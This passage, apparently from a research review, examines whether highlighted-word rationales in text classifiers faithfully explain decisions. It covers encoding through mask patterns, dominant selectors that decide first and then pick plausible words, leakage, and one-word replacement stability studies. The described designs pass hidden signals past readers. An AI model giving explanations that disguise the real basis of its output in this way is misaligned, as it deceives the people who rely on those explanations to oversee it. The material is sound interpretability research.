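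In a second experiment, accuracy with photographs was 73 percent when participants saw a single strongly activating image and 91 percent when they saw the full set of 18. People familiar with image networks did no better than laypeople. Accuracy also differed little between random units and units that other researchers had picked out as easy to interpret.

However, Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. One of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. A participant only had to notice what the examples had in common and pick the new photograph that shared it. If the examples showed dogs and only one of the new photographs did, a participant could answer correctly without knowing whether the unit detects dogs, fur or eyes.

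Most of the same researchers then set a task in which such differences matter. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of each with a plain square. Software placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants saw nine strongly activating images and were asked to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the unit detects a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should lower the activation much more than covering the body.

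Accuracy was 60 percent with no examples, about 68 percent with synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs. Showing both kinds together made no real difference. Accuracy stayed the same when Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything in the example photographs except the patch that mattered most to the unit, even though this nearly gives the answer away. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have given 63 percent. The two lead researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only one to six points, so a lack of effort or skill doesn't explain the low scores.

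The recognition test took place in a laboratory and the test with covered photographs took place online, which could have explained some of the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the recognition test online with 260 people.

| Examples shown | Recognition, laboratory | Recognition, online | Effect of covering a part, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | not tested | 60% |
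| Synthetic images | 82% | 65% | about 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 84% | 66–67% |

People shown example photographs recognised the right image 84 percent of the time online. But when they had to predict the effect of a change, such examples raised their accuracy by only six or seven percentage points over having no examples. Synthetic images did no better than photographs on this prediction task, where they should have had an advantage.

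The two tasks differ in more than the question people had to answer. In the recognition test, people also saw images that left the unit inactive, which several participants said had helped them. The two photographs they compared differed in almost everything, while the two copies in the other task differed only in the position of a square, and often not much in activation. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation, so some of the drop is due to the finer comparison rather than to having to reason about a change. In practice the two often occur together, because a small change to an input often has a small effect.

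Another, more basic reason to expect the drop is that a dog's eyes nearly always appear with its face, so photographs that activate an eye detector look much like those that activate a face detector. Either rule, eyes or face, gives the right answer for another typical image. The rules give different answers when the eyes are covered, and the examples contain little that would help anyone choose between them. The scene with the red cylinder posed the same problem. A set of typical examples may even hide the problem, because each one seems to confirm whichever rule the person has in mind.

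The averages also hide large differences between units. People could predict the effect of covering part of an image quite well for one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but for most units they were close to chance or slightly above it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also reports large differences between units in every network it examined. It looked for a simple property that would identify the units people understand, such as responding to only a few images, and found no strong relationship. We therefore can't assume that examples will work for a given component. Researchers have also found the strongest examples misleading for some neurons in language models.

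Selectors lack much of what makes image units easier to learn about from examples. A unit's activation is a single number, so software can rank a million images by it and show the extremes. A selector produces a mask, which has no highest value, and no obvious set of sentences shows the selector at its most typical. Zheng and colleagues' test also depended on a small change, because participants had to match selections to two almost identical sentences.

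## What a highlighted example leaves out

A highlighted example shows a text, the words the selector picked and usually the label. The selector read the whole text before picking those words, and the example doesn't show which parts of the text led to the choice. Most people would still take the picked words as the reason for the label, and so do some researchers. Brinner and Zarrieß, for instance, describe the design of Lei and colleagues as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

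### A decision made before the selection

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model in which a hidden classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative. The selector then marks the first word if the decision is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to reproduce the decision from the marked words alone. On a poster about their work, they call the hidden classifier the "mastermind" and the predictor the "puppet".

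Given "The movie was amazing", this selector marks "The" and the predictor outputs "positive". Given "The movie was dreadful", it marks "The movie" and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor only has to count the marked words. The model can be as accurate as the hidden classifier, although neither "amazing" nor "dreadful" reaches the predictor. The design's guarantee still holds for each mask, but replacing "dreadful" with "amazing" changes the label because it changes the mask.

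Anyone who saw a few of these examples would know that something was wrong, so Zheng and colleagues describe a disguised version. Its selector marks the three most positive words after a positive verdict and the three most negative words after a negative one, rating words by how close their vectors are to those of words on a ready-made list. For the sentence "The plot is thin, slow and predictable, but the cast is warm, funny and charming," the rationale is "warm funny charming" after a positive verdict and "thin slow predictable" after a negative one. Both look sensible, but the verdict may rest on something else, such as the length of the review or the name of an actor, and no example would show it.

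Developers could train a single network to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selector, and the result would look like any other rationale model. A flexible selector could also learn this behaviour in ordinary training without anyone intending it.

In the crude version, the marked words mean nothing and the selector passes on its verdict through how many it marks, which is the purest form of encoding. In the disguised version, the marked words do support the label, but the predictor receives evidence for only one side. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already described both failures in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect, such as in the positions of the marked words or the punctuation among them. They call a selector dominant if it makes the decision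 itself and then picks words that will lead the predictor to the same decision.

One example of a dominant selector is a model that learned to select words by imitating human highlights. Suppose it is given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In its training data, "Iran" was even more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" was. But people avoid giving a country as their reason, so the selector labels the review negative because of "Iran" and highlights "disappointed". A reader would conclude that the model gave too much weight to "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

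Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of encoding in real models. They trained a separate network to predict a model's label from its mask alone, without the words.

| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | Bastings and colleagues' model | Jain and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, two classes | 50% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| News articles, four topics | 25% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
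| Longer film reviews, two classes | 50% | 69.1% | no result | 54.2% |

The masks clearly contain some information about the label, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors use it. A harmless selector's masks could contain such information too, for instance if enthusiastic reviewers tend to put their verdict first. The figures are lowest for Jain and colleagues' method, which trains the predictor separately, so training doesn't push the selector to develop a code. This fits the suspicion that joint training encourages encoding, though three models are too few to establish it.

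### Why training can reward encoding

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that encoding can even be the best possible solution to the training task. If the text fully determines the label, there are no more classes than words, and each additional selected word increases the training loss, then a selector and predictor trained together reach the lowest loss by selecting at most one word per text.

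The proof works by counting masks. A text of D words has D + 1 masks that select at most one word. If there are at most D classes, the selector can reserve a different one of these masks for each class. It works out the label and outputs the matching mask, and the predictor looks up the label for that mask. The prediction is already perfect, so selecting more words can't reduce the error and only adds to the penalty. For the film sentence with 17 units and five labels, the selector could mark nothing for the most common label and only the first, second, third or fourth word for the others.

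The trick works almost as well when the label is uncertain, as it often is in real texts, because a mask can also stand for a set of probabilities. The film sentence has 1 + 17 + 136 = 154 masks with at most two selected words. The selector's choice of mask could therefore indicate which of 154 different sets of probabilities for the five labels to output, and the predictor would not need to use the words themselves.

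The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not find. It also assumes a penalty that is lower when fewer words are selected. Under the length penalty that is now standard, selecting a single word no longer gives the lowest penalty, but the selector can still encode the label in its choice of words, because there are thousands of ways to select five words from the film sentence.

Jethani and colleagues show how far encoding can go with L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together. They applied it to images of handwritten digits and let the selector pass on just one of the 784 pixels. The model still identified 96.0 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel is weak evidence of which digit an image contains, but the predictor could learn which digit each location stood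 for. To check this, they gave the same pixels to an evaluator that had trained on random sets of pixels and had never learned the code. It was right 11.4 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

Jethani and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one. L2X was right 75 percent of the time, but the evaluator was right only 54 percent of the time with the same selected regions, barely better than a coin toss. Both tests used images, and Jethani and colleagues deliberately chose the settings that selected the fewest regions without losing much accuracy, so the results don't show that Zheng and colleagues' film-review selectors, which pick about a quarter of the words, rely on encoding to the same extent.

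### Words that decide the selection without appearing in it

A selector can also pass on relevant evidence and still leave out something important. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. Images of the heart are the best guide to a patient's risk when the troponin level is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative when it is normal. The selector can use the level to choose which of the two to pass on. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether the level was abnormal, so it doesn't need the level itself. As a result, none of the explanations include the troponin level, even though it matters for every patient.

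Jethani and colleagues call this a control-flow feature, meaning one that only determines which other features matter. They prove that if each case depends on a different set of features and each selected feature is penalized, the best solution always leaves out the control-flow feature. They tested three jointly trained methods on artificial data in which one variable determined which of the others mattered. The methods selected this variable in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, although it mattered in all of them. The theorem implies that the figure should be zero, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the selections that did occur to incomplete training and to limits that left room for extra features.

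A feature may also appear in some explanations and be missing from others where it matters just as much. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at higher temperatures. The selector can give the predictor the temperature on cold days and omit it on warm ones, so the predictor learns that a missing temperature means warm weather. Someone studying the examples would conclude that temperature matters only when it is cold. Ellinson and colleagues derive a minimum rate at which such models misidentify the important features, and the rate in their experiments was often close to it.

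Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example with text. Her model follows four rules, in this order:

- If the text contains "very good", it selects "very" and outputs a score of 1.
- If the text contains "not good", it selects "not" and outputs −0.8.
- If the text contains "good", it selects "good" and outputs 0.8.
- Otherwise it selects nothing and outputs 0.

For "The movie is very good", the example shows "very" highlighted and the top score. But the selector highlighted "very" only because "good" followed it. In "The movie is very long", it would highlight nothing, and the score would be 0. Someone who had seen only sentences with a plain "good" would have no reason to doubt the model, because the rationales for those sentences do contain the word that decides the score.

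### A definition of leakage

All these selectors reveal something through their choice of words that the words themselves don't say. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, worked out exactly when this cannot happen. Write h for the mask, x for the full input, y for the label and x_S for the selected values. There is no leakage if and only if, for every possible selection,

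p(h | x_S) = p(h | x, y).

The probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. A deterministic selector must therefore give the same mask to any two texts that have the same words in the selected positions.

Oosterhuis and colleagues use a small example to show how a violation works. Its two features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its label is their sum.

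| First feature | Second feature | What the selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

If the first feature is 1, the sum could be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so the predictor can safely answer 2. It can work out the label in the other three rows in the same way, so it is always right even though it receives only three of the eight values. If the selector always showed the first feature, the predictor would be right half the time.

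The first and third rows together show the violation. The first feature is 1 in both, but the selector passes it on in only one of them, so the second feature must have influenced the choice. One such pair proves leakage, whereas proving its absence requires ruling out every possible pair. In the film sentence about "weird resonances", the selector did not pick "role", so if replacing "role" with "character" changes the mask, the selector leaks.

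The condition is very strict. If a selector must show exactly one of the two features, the probability of showing each feature may depend only on that feature's value. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values, which is possible only if both are constant, so the selector has to choose without regard to the features' values. Oosterhuis and colleagues accept this as an unavoidable consequence of their definition, and their own method, sequential unmasking, starts with such a choice.

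Even a selector that marks every word on a published list would fail the test, because replacing an unmarked word with one from the list would change the mask while leaving the originally selected words the same. Such a selector leaks only the fact that the unmarked words aren't on the list, and anyone with the list could predict its selections perfectly. Leakage therefore means that the marked words don't fully account for the selection, but a selector that leaks can still be understood by people.

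Oosterhuis and colleagues also calculated the best accuracy that a selector without leakage could reach on an artificial task with ten features. All four existing methods they tested exceeded that accuracy, which is possible only with leakage. Jethani and colleagues had designed one of the four to prevent encoding.

### How little ten examples settle

Suppose the selector is as simple as possible and marks a word whenever it is on a fixed list. Ten sentences of twenty words contain at most 200 different words, so ten examples show for at most 200 words whether they are on the list. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, at least 9,800 others could be on the list or not, so at least 2^9,800 different lists fit all ten examples. In practice the examples cover even fewer words, because words such as "the" and "film" repeat.

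A neural selector may mark "solid" in one sentence and skip it in the next, because it doesn't work from a fixed list. An example therefore doesn't show how the selector will treat even the same words in other sentences. Ten masks for twenty-word sentences provide only 200 ones and zeros, while each of Zheng and colleagues' models has about 7.3 million parameters.

As with the red cylinder, different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose selector A marks every word that expresses a judgement. Selector B first classifies the whole sentence, then marks only the judgement words that agree with that classification, much like Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector.

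| Sentence | Selector A marks | Selector B marks |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb. | superb | superb |
| A stale and tedious sequel. | stale, tedious | stale, tedious |
| The songs are charming and the jokes are funny. | charming, funny | charming, funny |
| The jokes are stale, but the acting is superb. | stale, superb | superb |

The first three sentences can't distinguish the selectors, and more sentences like them wouldn't help, because their judgement words all agree. The fourth distinguishes them if B labels it positive. That wouldn't prove that B is the right account, because a selector that marks judgement words and ignores everything before "but" also fits all four sentences.

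The examples should therefore include cases on which the plausible rivals disagree. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the same standard to language models that give reasons for people's decisions. A program that learns the decision first and then writes plausible reasons might score as well as one that has found the real reasons, and the test then wouldn't show that either explains the decision. Researchers should name such rivals in advance and choose evidence that distinguishes them. For rationale selectors applied to film reviews, this would mean showing mixed reviews rather than random ones.

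The counting argument exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because people don't start from 2^9,800 equally likely lists. They expect a selector of film reviews to pick words such as "dull" and "moving" and to skip "the" and "of". If they are right, a few examples are enough to confirm it, and they can extend the rule to thousands of words they haven't seen. They are partly right about the selector that Zheng and colleagues trained by sampling. Adjectives made up 10 percent of the words in the test sentences but 31 percent of the words it selected. However, nouns made up 34 percent of the selection, and far fewer people would have guessed which nouns it would select.

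Readers may also rule out the correct explanation because of what they expect marked words to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg list what people might reasonably assume about these words, for example that they support the decision, are sufficient for it, or include everything that influenced it. They say a model that selects first and predicts second guarantees none of these. They also think it unlikely that anyone would assume the pattern of marks alone determines the label, yet an encoding selector works that way. Their list comes from their own reasoning rather than a survey, but probably few readers would suspect a code behind "warm funny charming".

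### Penalising the selector for what it leaves out

If a selector encodes the label in one or two trivial words, all the real evidence remains in the unselected text. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use this fact to discourage encoding. They add a second predictor, the complement predictor, which tries to work out the label from the unselected words alone. The selector then pays the penalty

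max(0, L_p − L_c + m),

where L_p is the ordinary predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss and m is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the ordinary one by at least m. A selector that marks only the first one or two words would leave "amazing" or "dreadful" behind, the complement predictor would do well, and the selector would pay.

The penalty improves rationales. One beer review begins "really cloudy, lots of sediment" and calls the beer "pretty gross". A selector given the predicted label as an extra input, but no penalty, marked a full stop, "looks" and "no" twice. With the penalty, it marked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges that giving the selector the predicted label makes encoding more likely, and calls the penalty critical for such a model.

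Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector can satisfy the penalty and still use its code. It selects all the relevant words and adds either the first word or the first two words as a signal. No evidence remains in the unselected text, but the predictor can still base its prediction on the signal alone. The penalty applies only to what the selector leaves out, so it can't prevent this. The fuller rationale also makes the problem harder to notice because it looks much more reasonable.

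The complement predictor might learn to detect this particular signal, because the gaps in the unselected text mirror the selection. But other signals would be harder to detect. The selector could add a filler word to its selection, with an even number of letters for "positive" and an odd number for "negative". The complement predictor would see a gap where the word had been, but usually couldn't tell how long the word was. So the penalty discourages crude encoding but doesn't rule out encoding in general.

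### Choosing words before or after the prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the steps are in the wrong order. As long as the selector learns from the labels, nobody can rule out that it makes a hidden prediction first, in which case the model predicts, selects and predicts again. A selector with no information about the task could produce a summary free of hidden predictions, but they know of no model that has one. They therefore propose making the prediction openly, from the full text. A selector then chooses words, and the software checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can't influence the label, which is already set, and the model keeps the accuracy of a full-text classifier. By comparison, on the longer film reviews Lei and colleagues' design made 22 percent more errors than a full-text classifier.

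To make the chosen words informative, Jacovi and Goldberg let the user ask why the model preferred one label to another. In one of their examples, a model labeled a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model labeled it as business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the label back to science and technology. A developer learns which words changed the label and can check this by running the model.

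Zheng and colleagues want selection to come before prediction. They think the selector should collect all the relevant evidence without favouring any answer, and the predictor should then weigh it. They agree that a hidden decision in the selector would ruin this arrangement, but they blame people's inability to understand the selector. People who understood it could recognise a hidden classifier and reject the model. Zheng and colleagues also object to the checking step, because it runs the predictor on sentences with most of the words removed. These don't resemble normal text, so the predictor's output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by including randomly masked texts in the training, though that doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on every fragment.

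Jacovi and Goldberg's check shows for each example that the marked words are enough to produce the label. It doesn't show what originally produced the label, because the predictor read the entire text and remains a black box. The understandable selector that Zheng and colleagues propose would explain more of this, but they don't say how to build one.

A method that selects words to explain a class the model has already predicted can make that class look more likely than it is, because it may omit evidence for the alternatives. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove this in *Don't be fooled* and illustrate this kind of distortion with a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission may be 55 percent but appear to be 80 percent if the highlight omits "denies". Jacovi and Goldberg's check would not catch this if the model predicts readmission whenever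 the chance is above 50 percent, because the label is the same at both figures.

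## How selections change when one word is replaced

A highlighted example doesn't show which unselected words influenced the selection, but a simple experiment can reveal some of them. If someone replaces one word in a text, runs the selector again and gets a different mask, the selector's choice depended on that word. Zheng and colleagues ran this experiment on the 2,210 test sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used replacements that should preserve the meaning, such as "character" for "role", because they expected a selector to produce the same rationale when the content and the verdict stayed the same.

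### The two models

Zheng and colleagues compared a model that used continuous relaxation, following Bastings and colleagues, with one that used policy gradient, the sampling method of Lei and colleagues. Each took about 15 minutes to train on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They trained the relaxed model once, then trained seven sampled models with different penalties for selecting words and kept the one whose share of selected words was closest to the relaxed model's. The relaxed model selected 24.9 percent of the words in the test sentences and the sampled one 23.1 percent, so any difference in stability is unlikely to come from one model selecting more words.

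The relaxed model gave the right label to 47.3 percent of the test sentences and the sampled model to 43.3 percent. Both results are well above guessing, since the most common of the five labels covers only 26 percent of the whole collection. But both models had trouble with neutral sentences, which make up 19 percent of the collection. The relaxed model labeled only 8.9 percent of the test sentences neutral, and the sampled model 1.6 percent.

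For the relaxed selector, Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected if its value was above zero, so a word that reached the predictor at 2 percent of its strength counted the same as one at full strength.

### Finding a replacement

Software made the replacements in four steps:

1. It picked a noun, verb or adjective and hid it.
2. BERT, which learned to fill gaps in text during its training, proposed 30 words for the gap.
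3. The software looked up the hidden word in WordNet, a database that groups words by shared meaning, and listed every word that shares at least one of its senses.
4. If any of BERT's proposals were on that list, the software used the one BERT ranked highest. Otherwise it left the word alone.

BERT was meant to keep the sentence natural and WordNet to preserve its meaning, but neither check is strict. WordNet covers every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. Zheng and colleagues published ten randomly chosen replacements. One turned "volume", in the sense of loudness, into "mass", and another turned "not so much bad as bland" into "not so often bad as bland". Three only changed a word's inflection, for example from "is" to "be".

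Five graduate students with experience in machine learning checked 20 replacements each. They saw the original rationale and label along with both versions of the sentence, and judged whether the label should change. They thought it should stay the same for 91 of the 100 replacements. Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 84 to 95 percent.

Zheng and colleagues add that the old rationale was still adequate for all 91 sentences. This second finding is weaker than it sounds. On the published form, the questions about the rationale follow the words "If yes", so they seem to apply only when a student thought the label should change. Even if the old rationale is still adequate, another may be too. For example, if a review calls a film charming and funny, either word supports a positive label.

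The models' labels also shifted a little. The share of sentences that the sampled model labelled positive rose by 5.0 percentage points, and no other label's share changed by more than 1.9 points in either model. These figures don't show how many individual predictions changed, because opposite changes cancel out and sentences with many replaceable words count several times.

For the main analysis, Zheng and colleagues kept only the replacements that left the model's label unchanged. This makes the test fairer to the selectors, since a new label might have different reasons behind it.

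### How often selections changed, and where

| Words selected or dropped after the replacement | Relaxed selector | Sampled selector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| One | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The relaxed selector changed its selection after 33.5 percent of replacements and the sampled selector after 22.6 percent. If the students' ratings are representative, about nine in 100 replacements altered the sentiment. Even if every one of those changed the selection, they would explain less than half of the changes for either selector.

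In two of the published examples, the replacement looks harmless to a reader. The relaxed selector picked different words when "form" replaced "kind" in the sentence "If nothing else, this movie introduces a promising, unusual kind of psychological horror." The sampled selector also picked different words when "tale" replaced "story" in a review that begins "This delicately observed story, deeply felt and masterfully stylized, is a triumph".

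The two selectors differed most in where the changes occurred. For the sampled selector, 78.3 percent of the changes were at the replaced word itself: it picked the old word and not the new one, or the reverse. For the relaxed selector this share was only 29.6 percent. Combining these shares with the frequencies above gives approximate rates:

| Per 100 replacements | Relaxed selector | Sampled selector |
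|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the selection | 33.5 | 22.6 |
| Changes at the replaced word | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| Changes at other words | 30.3 | 5.2 |

The sampled selector was therefore more sensitive to the replaced word itself, and the relaxed selector was less stable overall only because its selection of other words changed nearly six times as often. Zheng and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the replaced word and the words whose selection changed. That describes the relaxed selector much better than the sampled one, whose selection changed mostly at the replaced word.

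When replacing a word changed whether other words were selected, Zheng and colleagues also measured how far those words were from the replaced one. The distance was about the same in short and long sentences, which suggests that both selectors rely mostly on nearby words. It was about twice as large for the relaxed selector, whose changes were often five or more words away.

The changes were spread fairly evenly from the beginning to the end of sentences, and across many sentences. Among sentences with the same number of possible replacements, very few had selections that changed with almost every replacement. Someone trying to learn when selections change therefore can't rely on a simple rule about position or a short list of difficult sentences.

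### Which changes are leakage

The no-leakage condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, under which two texts with the same words in the selected positions must get the same mask, helps to interpret these changes. Let x be the original sentence with mask h, and x′ the altered sentence with mask h′. The sentences differ only in word i, and the masks are different. There are three possibilities:

- The selector left out word i in x. All the words that h selects are then the same in both sentences, so x ⊙ h = x′ ⊙ h, and the condition requires x′ to get the mask h too. It got h′ instead, so the selector leaks.
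- The selector left out word i in x′. The same argument applies with the two sentences exchanged.
- The selector picked word i in both sentences. The selected words then differ, so the condition allows the masks to differ as well.

When the selection changes at the replaced word, one of the two masks leaves that word out, which violates the condition. Both selectors therefore leak, with at least 12.7 violations per 100 replacements for the relaxed selector and 18.7 for the sampled one, or about 38 and 83 percent of the replacements that changed a selection. The rest are also violations unless the selector picked the replaced word both times, but the published results don't separate these cases.

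However, this only proves that the selections depend on words outside them, not that the models passed the label through the choice of words. Even a harmless selector that marks the words on a fixed list violates the condition when "solid" replaces "strong" and only "strong" is on the list. Most of the sampled selector's changes look like this, as if it selected each word largely independently of the others.

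The experiment can also miss real cheating. Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that signals a hidden verdict by whether it marks one word or two. It would pass this test, because its mask stays the same as long as the label does. A selector can also be unstable without cheating. Zheng and colleagues suggest that unstable selections could serve as subtle cues for the predictor, which is possible, but to show this they would have to test whether the predictor responds to the cues.

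### Whether a one-word change matters

These selectors pick about five words from a twenty-word sentence, so dropping one removes a fifth of the rationale, which a reader would notice. But only a small share of the whole mask changes. The relaxed selector changed 43 entries per 100 replacements and the sampled selector 24, so in sentences of this length about 98 or 99 percent of the entries stayed the same.

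How much a change matters also depends on the word. Adding "not" to the rationale "exactly flattering" would reverse its apparent meaning. Adding "the" would change nothing for a reader, but it might still affect the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes a positive beer review that the predictor labelled correctly even though the selector had picked only a full stop. In a related experiment from the same paper, a predictor learned to label about 95 percent of its training reviews correctly from fragments chosen without regard to the label. A predictor trained on full reviews labelled only about 58 percent correctly from the same kind of fragments, so they contained little real evidence. What the first predictor had learned also didn't carry over well to new reviews. Predictors can therefore treat meaningless words as signals, at least during training. Zheng and colleagues'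 main analysis, though, excluded the cases where the label changed.

Some of the changes may come from the cut-off between selected and unselected words, since a tiny shift in the selector's output can move a word from just below the cut-off to above it. For the relaxed selector, a value that rises from 0 to 0.01 counts as a change, just as a rise from 0 to full strength does, even though the smaller rise leaves the predictor's input almost the same. Comparing the values themselves would separate these cases and might reduce the gap between the two selectors.

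Near-synonyms may not be equivalent for a model. The models learned from 8,544 sentences, in which "strong" and "solid" may appear in different kinds of reviews. Of the 14 published examples of changed selections, five only alter the inflection of a verb, and four of these introduce grammatical errors, as in "This road movie give you emotional whiplash". A person can ignore the mistake, but the selector had probably seen few such sentences in training. Part of the instability may therefore be a reaction to unusual language rather than to a harmless change of wording.

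These objections weaken the claim that the selectors are faulty more than the claim that they are hard to understand. A selector may treat "strong" and "solid" differently because of how each word appeared in the training data, but a reader who doesn't know that data still can't predict the difference.

It would help to know how much other explanations change in the same situation, or how consistently people mark reasons themselves, but Zheng and colleagues made neither comparison. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, come close to the first. They applied the attribution method SHAP to BERT-type classifiers of film reviews, using the original reviews and versions that software had paraphrased with WordNet. However, they measured consistency by comparing the word scores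 of different reviews with the same label, not those of each review and its own paraphrase. Their measure therefore can't show how much an explanation changes when the wording does, or whether selectors are more or less stable than SHAP.

### Whether later models are more stable

Two small models from 2021, each trained only once, provide limited evidence about a whole class of models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the more accurate model may have been less stable because of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. With only one model of each kind, the difference in stability could just as well come from the training method or from chance.

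Rationale models have since become much more accurate. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, built one from two copies of BERT and tested it on sorting film reviews into two classes. Its accuracy was 91.2 percent using 9.7 percent of the text, compared with 91.4 percent for a classifier given the full text, averaged over ten training runs each. Zheng and colleagues' task of sorting single sentences into five classes is harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Dai and Goebel judge their models by accuracy at a given rationale length and don't test whether the selections are stable. They also acknowledge that selectors and predictors can still learn hidden codes. Brinner and Zarrieß list six common problems of rationale models, but sensitivity to small edits isn't one of them.

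Two later studies changed the input by inserting text instead of replacing a word. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added misleading sentences to see whether selectors built on BERT would ignore them. In one example, they added "The tea looks horrible." to a favourable beer review, and the selector left out "horrible". With the most misleading additions, the rationale models often lost less than 10 percent of their performance, while ordinary classifiers lost 11 to 27 percent. But the results depended considerably on the added sentence's wording and position. Training on rationales marked by people didn't reliably help, and in some cases accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points more with it than without it.

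In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to change the rationale without changing the label. They tested five kinds of rationale model on five collections of texts. They inserted five groups of five tokens into each text, using the model's gradients to search for the most disruptive ones. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, but the selectors chose more punctuation, other meaningless tokens and inserted text. Neither using BERT nor training on human-marked rationales prevented this. Agreement with human rationales fell by more points with BERT than with a small recurrent network, although the relative loss was smaller because BERT's agreement had started higher.

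Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested how far a selection can shift when someone with full access to the model looks for its weak points. The inserted strings are often gibberish, and an ordinary change of wording might have much less effect. Still, the result shows that a stronger language model does not by itself make selections stable. None of these later studies repeats the one-word test, so it is unknown how often a current selector would change its mask after a harmless replacement.

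There is better evidence about another kind of stability, between models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, trained 14 BERT-based rationale models to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim. Seven could select 10 percent of the claim and document combined, and seven could select 20 percent. The claim is essential, since a classifier that saw only the documents was right just 56 percent of the time. Yet the models selected anywhere from 2 to 94 percent of the claim. Some that selected only 2 to 4 percent were still right on 75 to 77 percent of the test cases.

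Such a model must be getting information about the claim through the selector's choice of words. To confirm that this can happen, Holvoet trained further models with a penalty for selecting any part of the claim. The best of these selected none of the claim and were still right about 80 percent of the time, but an independent classifier given the same selected words was right only 49 percent of the time. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, one of these models selected only "papua", "guinea" and forms of "indonesia", mostly repeated, and correctly answered that the document supported the claim. An ordinary model selected most of the claim and got the answer wrong.

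This is much stronger evidence of encoding than a changed mask, although the independent classifier may also have performed poorly because it was trained on full texts, not fragments. A different addition to the training, which pushed the predictor to agree with such a classifier about the selected words, narrowed the range to between 60 and 98 percent of the claim. Without this addition, a person who had learned from examples how one selector behaved could retrain the same model on the same data and find that the new selector picked almost entirely different words.

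## The test in which users matched selections to sentences

The instability of selections matters less if people can learn to predict it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether graduate students who knew machine learning could do this. The study took each participant less than 15 minutes.

### The examples and the questions

Participants first saw ten pairs of sentences, each made up of a sentence from a film review and the same sentence with one word replaced. The words the selector had picked in each version were in bold. One pair was "Escapism in its purest form" and "Escapism in its purest kind".

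They then answered 20 questions. Each question showed a new pair of sentences twice, as options a and b, with different words in bold. One option showed the selector's real choices and the other a mismatched version. In one question that Zheng and colleagues published, the original sentence begins "Benefits from a strong performance from Zhao" and continues "but it's Dong Jie's face you remember at the end". The altered sentence replaces "strong" with "solid".

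| | Version with "strong" | Version with "solid" |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | "face" and "remember" not picked | "face" and "remember" picked |
| Option b | "face" and "remember" picked | "face" and "remember" not picked |

Both options contain the same two masks and differ only in which mask goes with which sentence. Zheng and colleagues' poster lists the result under forward simulation, but participants never had to mark any words.

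Participants answered 20 questions each, so the 80 answers came from four people, and 45 were correct. When asked afterwards how they had decided, some mentioned grammar and unusual word use, and there was also a good deal of guessing. Zheng and colleagues describe the score as basically the level of random guessing. They conclude that people understand the selector's instability poorly, even those with advanced knowledge of machine learning.

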